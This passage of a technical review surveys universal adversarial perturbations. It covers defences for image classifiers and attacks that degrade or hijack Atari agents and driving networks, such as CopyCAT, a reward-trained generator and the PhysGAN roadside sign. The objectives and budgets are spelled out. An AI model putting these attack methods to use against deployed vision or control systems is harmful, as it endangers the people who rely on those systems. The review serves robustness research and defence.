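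The defence depends heavily on the attacker behaving as expected. When Borkar and colleagues raised the maximum perturbation size for CaffeNet from 10/255 to 15/255, the rectifying network's score fell from 93.6% to 60.3%, only 6 points above the 54.3% of an undefended network. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that the rectifying network did very poorly against perturbations from a different algorithm, and that several simple image transformations worked better.

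An attacker who knows of the rectifying network can treat it and the classifier as one larger network and compute a perturbation against the combination. Borkar and colleagues did this and reached a fooling rate of 87%, compared with about 90% without a defence. Akhtar and colleagues had foreseen the problem in a footnote. They suggested keeping the rectifying network secret and expected their detector to catch the stronger perturbations, but Borkar and colleagues measured the 87% without the detector.

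Borkar and colleagues moved the cleaning inside the classifier by adding small units to up to six layers. These units repair the half of each layer's signals that perturbations disrupt most. They also trained the units on perturbations computed against the defence. An attacker with full knowledge of the defended classifier then reached a fooling rate of at most 42% on CaffeNet. On ResNet-152, accuracy under such an attack was 73.1%, slightly higher than with shared adversarial training.

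More recent cleaning methods use diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) describes them as promising but says they often require a lot of computation. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, one such method, DensePure, restored accuracy on perturbed images to 80.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12.1 points.

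### Measured robustness in 2026

RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, measures accuracy under per-input attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) reported new measurements for some of the ImageNet models, using 1,000 images. A convolutional network from 2023 classified 75.0% of clean images correctly and 53.6% under attack, and a transformer from 2024 classified 79.1% and 53.1%. Other available models may be more robust.

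If AutoAttack comes close to the worst per-input attack, these figures also imply that no universal perturbation of up to 4/255 can reduce these networks' accuracy much below 53% on the same images. They do not establish a similar limit for other norms, or for the 10/255 or 12/255 that universal attacks commonly use. For ten leading CIFAR-10 models on the March 2026 list, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points when the worst case covers several norms.

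Undefended CLIP models are far more fragile. A per-input perturbation of 1/255 can make one fail, according to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025).

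## Atari games and simulated walking

In 2017, Huang and colleagues ran experiments that used a new perturbation for every observation. Deep Q-networks (DQNs) were the easiest agents to disrupt in these experiments. A DQN estimates the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Attacking each observation separately is hard in practice because the agents' networks take in four frames at a time. An attacker who waits for all four before computing a perturbation would have to rewrite the agent's memory to change the first three, which are already stored there. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that an attacker with that much access doesn't need adversarial perturbations at all. They instead computed one perturbation in advance and added it to each frame as it arrived.

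### From labels to action values

The 2016 algorithm needed few changes. The attacker first records one episode of undisturbed play and copies the agent's network, so the attack is white-box. The attacker then keeps only the critical states, in which the choice of action makes an unusually large difference. This involves converting the Q-values in each state into positive numbers that add up to 1 (a softmax) and calculating their variance. For three actions, the variance is about 0.11 if the numbers are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0 if they are all equal. A state is critical if its variance is at least the average for the episode.

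The algorithm then goes through the critical states as it previously went through photographs, using DeepFool wherever the perturbation r doesn't yet change the agent's action in state s. With a as the current action and b as the alternative with the nearest decision boundary, each step is

$$\Delta r = \frac{|Q(s+r,b)-Q(s+r,a)|}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad w=\nabla Q(s+r,b)-\nabla Q(s+r,a)$$

This is DeepFool's formula for two labels, with the difference between two Q-values in place of the classifier's score. The algorithm stops once the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the critical states, or after a set number of passes.

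The study also included agents trained with PPO and A2C, two methods that train a policy alongside a critic. For these agents, the attacker copies the critic and derives action values from it. Researchers still compute fixed perturbations from recorded play. For example, *CIVA* (2026) uses one as a baseline attack on agents that learn a model of their world.

### One pattern or four

Tekgul and colleagues compared three universal attacks. UAP-S has a separate pattern for each of the four positions in the stack of frames, or 28,224 values in total, so the attacker has to know which position a frame will take. UAP-O adds the same pattern of 7,056 values to every frame, which makes it the closest equivalent to adding one fixed change to every photograph. The algorithm computes this pattern by averaging each DeepFool perturbation over the four frames.

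OSFW(U) is based on an earlier attack, OSFW, and doesn't use DeepFool. OSFW averages the gradients over the first states of an episode, takes the sign as FGSM does, and adds the result to the remaining states of that episode. It has to compute a new perturbation for each episode, so its perturbations are universal only across the frames within an episode. OSFW(U) instead averages the gradients over the recorded episode and uses the resulting perturbation in every later one.

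### Scores under attack

Tekgul and colleagues trained nine agents, one with each of the three algorithms on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. They averaged each return over ten episodes. Their largest budget was 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or 2.55 out of 255, about a quarter of the usual budget for photographs. At this budget, every attack ruined the play of every agent except the PPO agent on Freeway. The DQN agents scored as follows:

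| Attack, budget 0.01 | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM, new perturbation for each state | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| OSFW, new perturbation for each episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | 0.5 |

UAP-S cut all nine agents' returns by more than half with a budget of only 0.004, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Random noise made no significant difference at any budget.

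OSFW(U) only averages gradients, yet it did about as well as the attacks based on DeepFool. Tekgul and colleagues suspected that this was because successive frames of an Atari game are so alike. They tried OSFW(U) on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs and a budget of 10 out of 255, and it fooled the network on at most 30% of them, compared with 78% for the 2016 algorithm. This supports the view that a perturbation is easier to find for all the frames of one game than for unrelated photographs.

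The PPO agent on Freeway was more robust partly because the attacks changed fewer of its actions. In some episodes, OSFW(U) changed only 20% to 30% of them, and the return stayed high.

Adding a stored pattern to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. The games run at 60 frames per second, so a new frame arrives about every 17 milliseconds. FGSM is also fast enough for this, taking 1.3 milliseconds against the DQN agent on Pong and 2.1 against the other two. Universal perturbations are faster than FGSM, but this matters less than the fact that the attacker doesn't have to alter stored frames. OSFW took five to seven seconds to compute its perturbation during play, and the agent passed through about 100 states in that time. For the Pong agents, computing the perturbation in advance took 11 to 42 seconds with UAP-S and 56 to 138 seconds with UAP-O.

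In all these experiments, the researchers added the perturbation after the program had converted each frame to grey and shrunk it, so an attacker would need access to that point in the agent's software. The results don't show whether a pattern on the game's screen would survive the conversion.

### Simulated walking

For tasks with continuous actions, Tekgul and colleagues used two PPO agents that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) had trained for *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. One controls Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure, and the other a simulated humanoid. The agents receive numbers describing the body's state on a normalised scale, 17 for Walker2d and 376 for Humanoid, rather than images. A budget of 0.2 on this scale has no equivalent in pixels. Each input contains only one observation, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same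 attack here.

These agents have no list of actions whose Q-values an attacker could compare. The attacker instead looks for a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate V by more than a set amount α:

$$V(s+r) + \alpha < V(s)$$

The attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 to be effective. Tekgul and colleagues explain that lowering the critic's estimate doesn't necessarily make the policy choose a worse action. For example, a perturbed observation might lower V by making the walker seem about to fall, but the policy's response may still suit the walker's real position. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection, because V(s + r) is the value of the situation that the altered observation describes, while the attacker needs to know the value of the resulting action in the real situation.

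Zhang and colleagues' results with per-input perturbations show how much this matters. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for their ordinary PPO agents:

| Per-input attack | Walker2d, budget 0.05 | Humanoid, budget 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random changes | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Lowering the critic's estimate | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Changing the action as much as possible | 4,469 | 1,140 |
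| Using a new critic trained for the attack | 914 | 1,036 |

Attacking through the original critic did no more damage than random changes. The last attack in the table uses a new critic, trained to estimate the value of each action in the real situation and to keep that estimate from changing much when the action changes slightly. With this critic, a budget of 0.05 reduced Walker2d's return by 80%.

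The agents are therefore fragile well below 0.2, and Tekgul and colleagues needed a large budget more because of their objective than because of the agents. They suggest copying the policy itself and looking for the fixed perturbation that changes its actions most, but left this for future work. The comparison shows only that better per-input attacks exist, so a fixed perturbation might still need a larger budget than those attacks do.

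### Robust training and frame prediction

Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to train more robust agents. They call their model of the problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). In it, the attacker changes what the agent observes, while the game continues from its true state. For a DQN, they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\neq a^*}\big(Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big),\; -c\Big\}$$

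Here a* is the best action for the clean observation s, and B(s) contains every observation within the budget of s. The penalty reaches its minimum once a* beats every other action by at least the margin c, even for the worst observation in B(s). Training on Atari games used a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. At that budget, a per-input attack reduced an ordinary DQN's score in Pong from 21 to −21 but left the robust agent's at 21.

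Visual Foresight, an earlier defence, is designed to correct the agent's decisions during play. A second network predicts the current frame from the previous frames and actions. If the action values for the predicted frame differ too much from those for the actual frame, the defence flags an attack and chooses the action based on the predicted frame.

Tekgul and colleagues tested both defences on DQN agents. In Pong, the average returns were:

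| Defence and budget | FGSM | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training, 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Robust training, 0.02 | −14.6 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Robust training, 0.05 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Visual Foresight, 0.01 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| Visual Foresight, 0.02 | 21.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| Visual Foresight, 0.05 | 21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |

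The robust agent won every point at a budget of 0.01 but lost almost every point at 0.02, which is about five times the budget used in training. FGSM also beat it at 0.02, so the weakness isn't specific to universal perturbations. Tekgul and colleagues report that training with larger budgets led to poor performance.

On Freeway, the robust agent's score declined more gradually. It scored 30 without an attack, four points less than the ordinary agent, and between 29 and 30 at a budget of 0.02. At 0.05, its score fell to about 21.

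Visual Foresight fully restored the agent's performance against FGSM but not against any of the universal attacks. Tekgul and colleagues describe it as effective against UAP-S, but the defended agent's average score was 0.7, which means roughly even games for an agent that would win 21–0 without an attack. The defense did not help in Pong against OSFW(U).

Tekgul and Asokan (2023) suggest in *FLARE* that such failures occur partly because the earlier frames used for the prediction also contain the perturbation. FGSM perturbs those frames too, but its pattern changes from one input to the next. A fixed pattern is probably easier for the predictor to reproduce. If so, the predicted frame would mislead the agent in the same way as the real one.

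*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a more sophisticated per-input attack, which uses diffusion models to alter what the agent observes. On a PPO agent playing Pong, it did more damage than a standard gradient attack with a budget of 1/255, both with and without a defence.

### Detecting an attack from the agent's actions

Tekgul and colleagues' own defence, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3), monitors the order of the agent's actions rather than the images. It learns how often one action follows another from 12 undisturbed episodes, then sets a threshold by measuring how far 24 more depart from these frequencies. During play, it keeps a running count of the same action pairs and raises an alarm if their difference from the learned frequencies exceeds the threshold over a window of time.

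In Pong, AD3 detected all five attacks on all three agents at a budget of 0.01, without false alarms. In Freeway, it did so in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. Its worst Freeway results were with the PPO agent, where it missed half of the episodes under OSFW and 40% of those under OSFW(U) because these attacks changed few actions. Breakout was harder because attacked episodes can end after as few as 112 steps, before the running count has settled. For the DQN agent on Breakout, 30% of the alarms were false with most attacks. With OSFW(U), 80% were false, and AD3 missed 80% of the attacked episodes.

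AD3 doesn't help the agent play better. Tekgul and colleagues let the agent suspend a game of Pong when the alarm sounded and didn't count that game as lost, which brought the share of lost games to zero. This is useful only where the agent can stop. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about AD3 could perturb fewer frames to avoid detection, although that would weaken the attack.

### Does the perturbation force one action?

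A fixed perturbation might ruin an agent's play simply by making it repeat one action. Pong scores can't show whether this happened, because repeating the best single action scores −21 and random play scores −20.9, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard software for testing agents on Atari games. In Freeway, the same paper reports 21 for the best single action and 0 for random play. The ordinary agent scored 0.5 to 4 in Freeway under universal attack, so it wasn't constantly repeating the best action, but it could have been repeating a useless one. The robust agent scored 21.1 against all three universal attacks at a budget of 0.05, which is suspiciously close to the score for repeating the best action, although the two studies ran the game with different settings.

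Fooling rates don't show whether a perturbation forces a single action either. If an agent chooses Pong's six actions equally often, a perturbation that always forces the same one can have a fooling rate of at most 83%, the (K − 1)/K ceiling. Tekgul and Asokan measured fooling rates in Pong of 55% to 89% for perturbations computed with DeepFool and 85% to 95% for those computed from averaged gradients. But forcing an action that the agent rarely takes can change nearly all of its choices, so even rates above 83% could come from a single forced action. Fooling rates also count a switch from moving to moving while firing, even though the paddle moves the same way.

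Korkmaz counted the actions directly. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, took a single state from one episode, computed a small perturbation that changed the agent's action there, and added a perturbation in the same direction to every state of another episode. The l-2 budget was small enough that random noise of the same size hardly affected the score. The agents were a variant of DQNs, and Korkmaz measured the damage over ten episodes as

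$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{normal score} - \text{lowest score}}$$

The lowest score is what the agent gets by choosing the worst action in every state. The table gives the impact in per cent for perturbations computed with an elastic-net method, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels. The last column gives the share of changed actions that went to one particular type of action:

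| Game | New direction for each state | One direction, same game | One direction, another game | Random noise | Changes to one action type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 64.6 | 76.4 | 49.6 | 7.8 | 38.0 |
| RoadRunner | 82.1 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 2.7 | 27.9 |
| JamesBond | 9.8 | 61.2 | 91.0 | 3.8 | 34.5 |
| CrazyClimber | 75.0 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 5.4 | 70.8 |
| TimePilot | 81.5 | 51.7 | 31.2 | 3.1 | 18.5 |
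| Pong | 99.5 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 4.5 | – |

The perturbations favoured certain actions but did not force the policy into a single choice. CrazyClimber was the only game in which most of the changes were to the same action. In RoadRunner, the perturbations favoured two actions that both move the player left.

Korkmaz explains this preference with a linear policy, which works like the linear classifier with several labels. Adding a large enough multiple of one action's weight vector makes the agent choose that action in every state, provided that the vectors have similar lengths and aren't too alike. This lowers the agent's reward if the action is often a bad choice.

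In four of the six games, a single fixed perturbation did clearly more damage than a new one for each state. A fixed perturbation couldn't achieve a higher fooling rate than the best possible per-input perturbations, but lowering a score also depends on which wrong actions the agent takes and in what order. In JamesBond, the fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards an action that prevented it from jumping far enough over obstacles, whereas the per-input perturbations led to a variety of actions. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck in a position that almost any other action would have freed it from. But the advantage depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation. With Carlini and Wagner's method, the fixed perturbation did more damage only in CrazyClimber.

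Korkmaz also recorded which action the agent would have chosen at each step without the perturbation. The distribution of these actions was similar to that in normal play for RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, but differed considerably for Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber. This difference suggests that the attack had led the agent into situations it would rarely encounter in normal play. The perturbation still worked there, even though Korkmaz had computed it from a state in an undisturbed episode.

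### Transfer between agents and games

FLARE relies on perturbations that don't transfer. Tekgul and Asokan developed it to recognise stolen copies of an agent. They look for a fixed perturbation, which they call a mask, that misleads the owner's policy and any copies of it but not policies that someone else trained for the same game. The mask r has to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_V(s+r),\,\hat\pi_V(s)\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_i(s+r),\,\hat\pi_i(s)\big)$$

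Here π_V is the owner's policy and π_i an independent one. The hats mark the action each policy chooses without the mask, and the cross-entropy ℒ is large when the mask makes that action unlikely. The objective therefore rewards masks that change the owner's actions but not the independent policy's. The second term applies only in states where the two policies would normally choose the same action. Tekgul and Asokan average it over five independent policies. The budget is 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1.

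To test a suspect agent, they add the mask to its input for 40 steps and compare its actions with those of the owner's policy on the same masked frames. If the two agree at least half the time, the mask counts as a vote for "stolen", and the majority of up to ten masks decides. On Pong and MsPacman, exact copies agreed with the owner's policy almost all the time. Independent agents agreed less than half the time on average, and the majority vote never identified one as stolen. In Pong, copies trained for another 200 episodes still agreed 88% to 94% of the time.

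Masks computed with DeepFool were less durable. In Pong states where the owner's DQN and a retrained copy normally chose the same action, they agreed only 12% of the time when a DeepFool mask was added, compared with 92% for FLARE's masks. DeepFool moves inputs barely past the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can undo the effect.

The tests also show that agents can recover from a short attack. Applying a mask for forty steps caused, on average, 2% of the possible drop in score in MsPacman and 22% in Pong. The near-total defeats in the other Pong experiments came from perturbing the whole episode.

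Korkmaz's results seem to suggest the opposite. In the table, a direction computed in another game still had an impact of more than 80% in four of the six games. In JamesBond, it did more damage than a direction computed in JamesBond itself. With Carlini and Wagner's method, however, the impact across games remained above 90% only in RoadRunner and Pong and was below 4% in three of the others. Concentrating the change on fewer pixels may help it transfer. Huang and colleagues found something similar in 2017. For most combinations of game and algorithm, perturbations that made large changes to a few pixels worked almost as well on agents trained with a different algorithm as on the original agent.

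Robust training didn't remove the shared directions. Korkmaz computed perturbations on ordinary agents and added them to the inputs of agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method. The impact was 100% in Pong, 76% in BankHeist and 40% in RoadRunner. This is consistent with the robust agent's perfect score at a budget of 0.01, because Korkmaz limited the l-2 norm, which allows some pixels to change by much more than the 1/255 used in robust training. In later work, Korkmaz also found that robust agents are vulnerable to directions that don't depend on the policy, according to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025).

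Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to the games, arguing that agents learn similar fragile features from all of them. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the directions reveal an approximately linear structure in what the policies learn. The network's design is another possible cause. In Pong, perturbations computed on one variant of the DQN had an impact of at least 96% on four variants, even when the perturbations came from another game. But these variants are closely related, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the games from the effect of the network.

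FLARE's masks and Korkmaz's directions can both exist because a network has many universal perturbations. FLARE searches for perturbations that don't transfer to other policies, which doesn't rule out others that do. When Tekgul and Asokan left out the second term of the objective, the masks transferred to some extent. On PPO agents playing Pong, they produced 56% agreement between independently trained policies. On DQN agents, agreement was 37% for the policy most similar to the one used to compute the mask and 1% on average for the others.

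The two studies also define transfer differently. FLARE counts a mask as transferring only when it makes both agents choose the same action, whereas Korkmaz measures the drop in score, which any bad action can cause. If a mask makes the owner's agent move its paddle up and an independent agent move it down, FLARE records a disagreement, even though both may miss the ball. The "sea lion" perturbations for image classifiers transferred only in Korkmaz's broader sense.

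## Perturbations that choose the agent's action

The attacks on Atari agents counted as successful whenever the agent played badly, whichever wrong actions it took. An attacker may want a specific behaviour, such as making a car veer left or an agent pursue a different goal. One fixed perturbation seems poorly suited to this, because pursuing a goal usually requires different actions at different times.

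### One stored perturbation for each action

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, got around this problem with a small set of universal perturbations, one for each action the agent can take. Adding the perturbation for "left" to the current frame should make the agent move left, whatever the frame shows. The attacker also chooses any target policy they want the victim to follow. At each step, the attacker adds the stored perturbation for the action the target policy would take. If the perturbations always work, the victim follows the target policy exactly.

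Each perturbation in the library is universal across frames and episodes, but the attacker chooses among them based on the current state. The attacker therefore has to watch the game and run the target policy throughout. Schott and colleagues say CopyCAT needs no computation during play, which is true only if the attacker wants the same action at every step.

To compute the library, Hussenot and colleagues recorded 10,000 frames of the victim's undisturbed play. For each action a, they looked for the perturbation δₐ that makes the victim most likely to choose a, averaged over the recorded frames:

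$$\max_{\delta_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\log \pi\big(a \mid o_t+\delta_a,\; o_{t-1},\, o_{t-2},\, o_{t-3}\big)\Big] - \alpha\,\|\delta_a\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta_a\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here π is the victim's policy, o_t is the newest frame, and the other three are the frames before it. Because of the logarithm, raising the action's probability from 1% to 10% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. The search therefore concentrates on frames where the victim is still unlikely to take the action, which helps make the perturbation universal. The term with α keeps the l-2 norm small. The paper prints a plus sign in front of this term, but that would reward larger perturbations, so the intended sign must be a minus.

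Hussenot and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the victim's weights but can't change frames the victim has already stored, so the perturbation applies only to the newest frame. The three older frames are clean in the formula used to compute the perturbations, but during an attack they contain the perturbations from the last three steps, which may have been for other actions. For example, the perturbation for "left" may have to work when the older frames contain two perturbations for "right" and one for "fire".

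### Copying a better player

The victims were DQN agents, and the target policy came from Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Hussenot and colleagues chose three Atari games in which Rainbow scores clearly higher than DQN: Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. The score could therefore be used to test whether the attack controlled the agent. Almost any disturbance can lower a score, but a DQN agent that scores as well as Rainbow under attack is probably playing like Rainbow. They averaged the results over five victims, with 80 runs each.

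CopyCAT made the victims take more than 99% of the intended actions, and their scores rose to Rainbow's level. This consistently required a budget of at least 0.04, presumably on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to about 10 out of 255. The universal perturbations of Tekgul and colleagues ruined ordinary agents' play with a quarter of that budget. The games and agents differ, but making an agent take a chosen action plausibly requires a larger change than preventing it from playing well.

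Many of the perturbations change most pixels by much less than the budget allows. For example, the perturbation for "do nothing" in Space Invaders had an l-2 norm of 0.78 with a per-pixel budget of 0.03. An FGSM perturbation, which changes every pixel by the full amount, would have a norm of 2.52.

For comparison, Hussenot and colleagues also used FGSM to compute a new perturbation for each frame, again changing only the newest frame, to make the victim take the action that Rainbow would take. In Space Invaders, at most about 75% of the actions matched, and the victim's score did not reach Rainbow's in any of the three games. Schott and colleagues nevertheless describe universal perturbations as less effective than per-input ones. The two accounts can both be right because FGSM takes a single gradient step, while CopyCAT optimises each perturbation at length before the game starts. A per-input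 attack with as many steps could do at least as well, but Hussenot and colleagues did not test such attacks because they would be too slow during play.

The experiments also showed that controlling most of the victim's actions isn't enough to control its behaviour. With one setting, CopyCAT imposed 85% of the intended actions, yet the victim's score never reached Rainbow's. The remaining errors evidently added up, even though the target policy can correct some of them as it responds to each new situation.

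*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) warns that a robot can also drift off course over a long run when an attack tries to make its actions match those of a reference policy.

In another test, CopyCAT also made an untrained DQN with random weights follow Rainbow's policy. All the skill therefore came from the target policy. FGSM did at least as well as CopyCAT on this victim, so the stored perturbations had an advantage only with trained agents.

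Hussenot and colleagues also tried a black-box version on Air Raid. They computed 100 candidate perturbations for each action on four surrogate DQNs, then submitted perturbed frames to the victim and kept the candidate that worked best. During this selection, the three older frames carried randomly chosen perturbations, as they would in a real attack. The attack worked, though less well than with access to the victim's weights, and they describe the result as preliminary.

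The same method works on photographs. A perturbation computed from only 80 images made VGG-16 label 88% of new images "tiger shark". The paper doesn't give the budget for this test, so the figure can't be compared with those for other targeted perturbations.

### Steering a simulated car

A library with one perturbation per action requires a finite set of actions. A car's steering angle can take any value in a range, so Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Driving*, targeted a steering direction instead. They attacked a convolutional network designed by NVIDIA that turns front-camera images directly into steering commands from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The network had learned to imitate human driving from 8,000 images from the Udacity driving simulator.

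The per-input attack uses FGSM. It raises the steering output y to push the car right and lowers it to push the car left. It doesn't need the correct steering angle, which an attacker wouldn't have while the car is moving.

The universal attack applies much the same algorithm as the 2016 attack to a recorded drive, but uses the sign of the steering output instead of the label. To make the model steer left, it finds input changes that turn the output negative, but adds only a small part of each to the perturbation. This produces one fixed perturbation for each direction.

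Wu and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the steering output, averaged over 800 attacks. The budget appears to be on a scale from 0 to 255:

| Budget | Random noise | Fixed perturbation | New perturbation for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.129 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.113 | 1.490 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 2.447 |

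With a budget of 1, the fixed perturbation moved the steering 55 times as far as random noise but less than a quarter as far as the per-input attack. Larger budgets hardly increased its effect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to stronger perturbations raising the output for some images and lowering it for others. But the table shows average absolute deviations, which would still grow if the output moved further in both directions. Another possible reason is that the algorithm stops adding to the perturbation once the steering output has the desired sign, so it may never use the larger budget.

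The car left the road within seconds under the per-input attack, while the fixed perturbation made it hard to control at sharp corners, because a perturbation that favours left makes it difficult to turn right. The paper's conclusion attributes both outcomes to the image-agnostic attack, evidently by mistake. Wu and colleagues show these outcomes in a video but don't report how often the car crashed, so the evidence for the difference in outcome is weaker than for the difference in steering.

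The network corrects its steering when the car drifts, which may explain why a small bias matters mainly at corners. Suppose the network steers back towards the centre by 0.01 for every centimetre the car is off course. A constant leftward bias of 0.11 would then push the car only 11 centimetres off course, where the correction cancels the bias. In a sharp right-hand bend, the network may already be using almost all the available steering, with too little left to cancel the bias. A per-input attack that shifts the output by 0.478 would overwhelm the correction even on a straight road.

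The per-input attack ran at 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor, fast enough for a moving car. The main advantage of the fixed perturbation here was therefore that it needs no camera images or gradients during the drive, rather than its speed.

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to steering and speed together. Its algorithm searches for one perturbation that shifts both outputs in chosen directions, and adjusts the weight of each goal during the search so that neither dominates. The experiments used 14 recordings of city driving and three driving networks. The average steering error was 29.2° and 25.6° on two networks but 3.5° on the third. Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h.

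These figures come from recorded drives, so the car never responds to the wrong commands and the network cannot correct them. Each perturbation is made for one recording, so it is universal only across the frames of that drive.

A fixed perturbation can also push the agent's action towards an exact value. *SteerTrace* (2026) computes one for world action models, which control robots and predict what will happen next. The perturbation is the same for all camera views and tasks in the training set, and the objective penalises the squared difference between the robot's action and the attacker's target. A second term is meant to preserve the model's prediction of the future.

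### A generator trained on the attacker's reward

CopyCAT needs a target policy that already reaches the attacker's goal. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, removed this requirement by training a generator through trial and error. The attacker only has to define a reward. In their version of Pong, the reward was one point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not this won the rally.

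The generator g takes in the victim's current state s, a stack of four frames, and outputs a perturbation for the whole stack. The victim is a DQN with fixed weights. Tretschk and colleagues treated the generator and the victim as one larger DQN and trained it for the attacker's reward, changing only the generator's weights θ:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r^A+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q\big(s'+g_\theta(s'),\,a'\big)-Q\big(s+g_\theta(s),\,a\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

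Here r^A is the attacker's reward for taking action a, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The first two terms together estimate the total future reward after action a, and the third is the victim's current estimate. As usual for a DQN, the future term comes from an older copy of the network, which makes training more stable. As the loss falls, the victim's outputs shift from estimating how many points it will win to estimating how often the ball will hit the middle of the line. The victim still picks the action with the highest output, so its choices now serve the attacker's goal.

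Tretschk and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of eight victims, three from OpenAI and five of their own. Without an attack, the victims hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames just by playing to win. With the generators, they hit it far more often, about as often as new agents trained from scratch for that purpose. The new agents weren't good at winning ordinary games, so the attacker's goal conflicted with the original one.

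The l-2 budget was about 2.8, with each value in the stack scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the stack's 28,224 values, this is a change of about 0.017 per value, or about 4 out of 255. The perturbations were visible, but Tretschk and colleagues judged that they wouldn't hinder a human player. With larger budgets the results varied more, possibly because training became unstable.

They compared the generator with an attack closer to CopyCAT. One of the agents trained for the middle of the line chose an action, and FGSM computed a perturbation to impose it on the victim. On the researchers' own five victims, this attack imposed 86% to 95% of the chosen actions and did about as well as the generator. On OpenAI's three victims, it imposed only 49% to 61% and did clearly worse than the generator. OpenAI's agents had trained for 200 million frames instead of 80 million, with fewer random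 actions towards the end, which may have made them more resistant to FGSM. CopyCAT failed to match Rainbow at 85%, so these results suggest that the share of actions an attacker must control depends on the task.

The generator learned to control the agents that FGSM could not, but it requires stronger assumptions. Training it takes the victim's gradients and a copy of the game. It also perturbs all four frames in the stack, including the three already stored, which CopyCAT leaves unchanged.

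### Generators of fixed perturbations

This generator computes each perturbation from the input image, so its perturbations aren't universal. Hayes and Danezis had already built a generator for classifiers that doesn't use the input image. Nobody appears to have published a similar generator for policies that outputs one fixed, full-frame perturbation for an agent.

In principle, replacing g(s) with g(z) in the formula above, where z is noise, would produce a universal perturbation. But such a perturbation can't signal "up" in one frame and "down" in the next. Any difference between the agent's actions would have to come from the frames themselves, and the perturbation would have to turn the agent's existing reactions into ones that suit the attacker. This may be possible for a simple bias, as with steering, but it is unclear whether it could make an agent aim a ball.

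*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes the closest published generator, which is trained to output a single image of a roadside sign that misleads a driving network throughout the car's approach. The generator takes in features from a 20-frame clip. During training, the program pastes the sign into every frame at the right size and angle, and the generator's loss falls as the total steering error grows. A discriminator keeps the sign similar to the original advertisement.

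The finished sign is fixed, but it is made for one scene and optimized to cause any steering error rather than a chosen one. On a version of the NVIDIA network, it caused root-mean-square steering errors of 8° to 12° in seven recorded scenes. Applying FGSM to the sign alone gave 2° to 4°, because it used only the middle frame of the clip. FGSM perturbations covering the whole image gave 10° to 15°, but they can't be physically reproduced because they also change areas such as the sky.

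Kong and colleagues also printed their signs and drove past them. With an altered Apple advertisement, the steering error stayed below 10° for the first 13 of 20 frames and was between 11° and 14° for the last seven, when the sign filled more of the picture. To see where such errors would lead, a person drove at 5 miles per hour and copied them by hand, and the car reached the kerb after ten seconds.

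More recent generators that control agents still produce perturbations that depend on the frame. *SEBA* (2025) trains a generator to push a single component of the agent's action, such as the force on one joint, into a chosen range. This attack succeeded more often than two others on every task tested.

### Fixed and frame-dependent steering on a real robot

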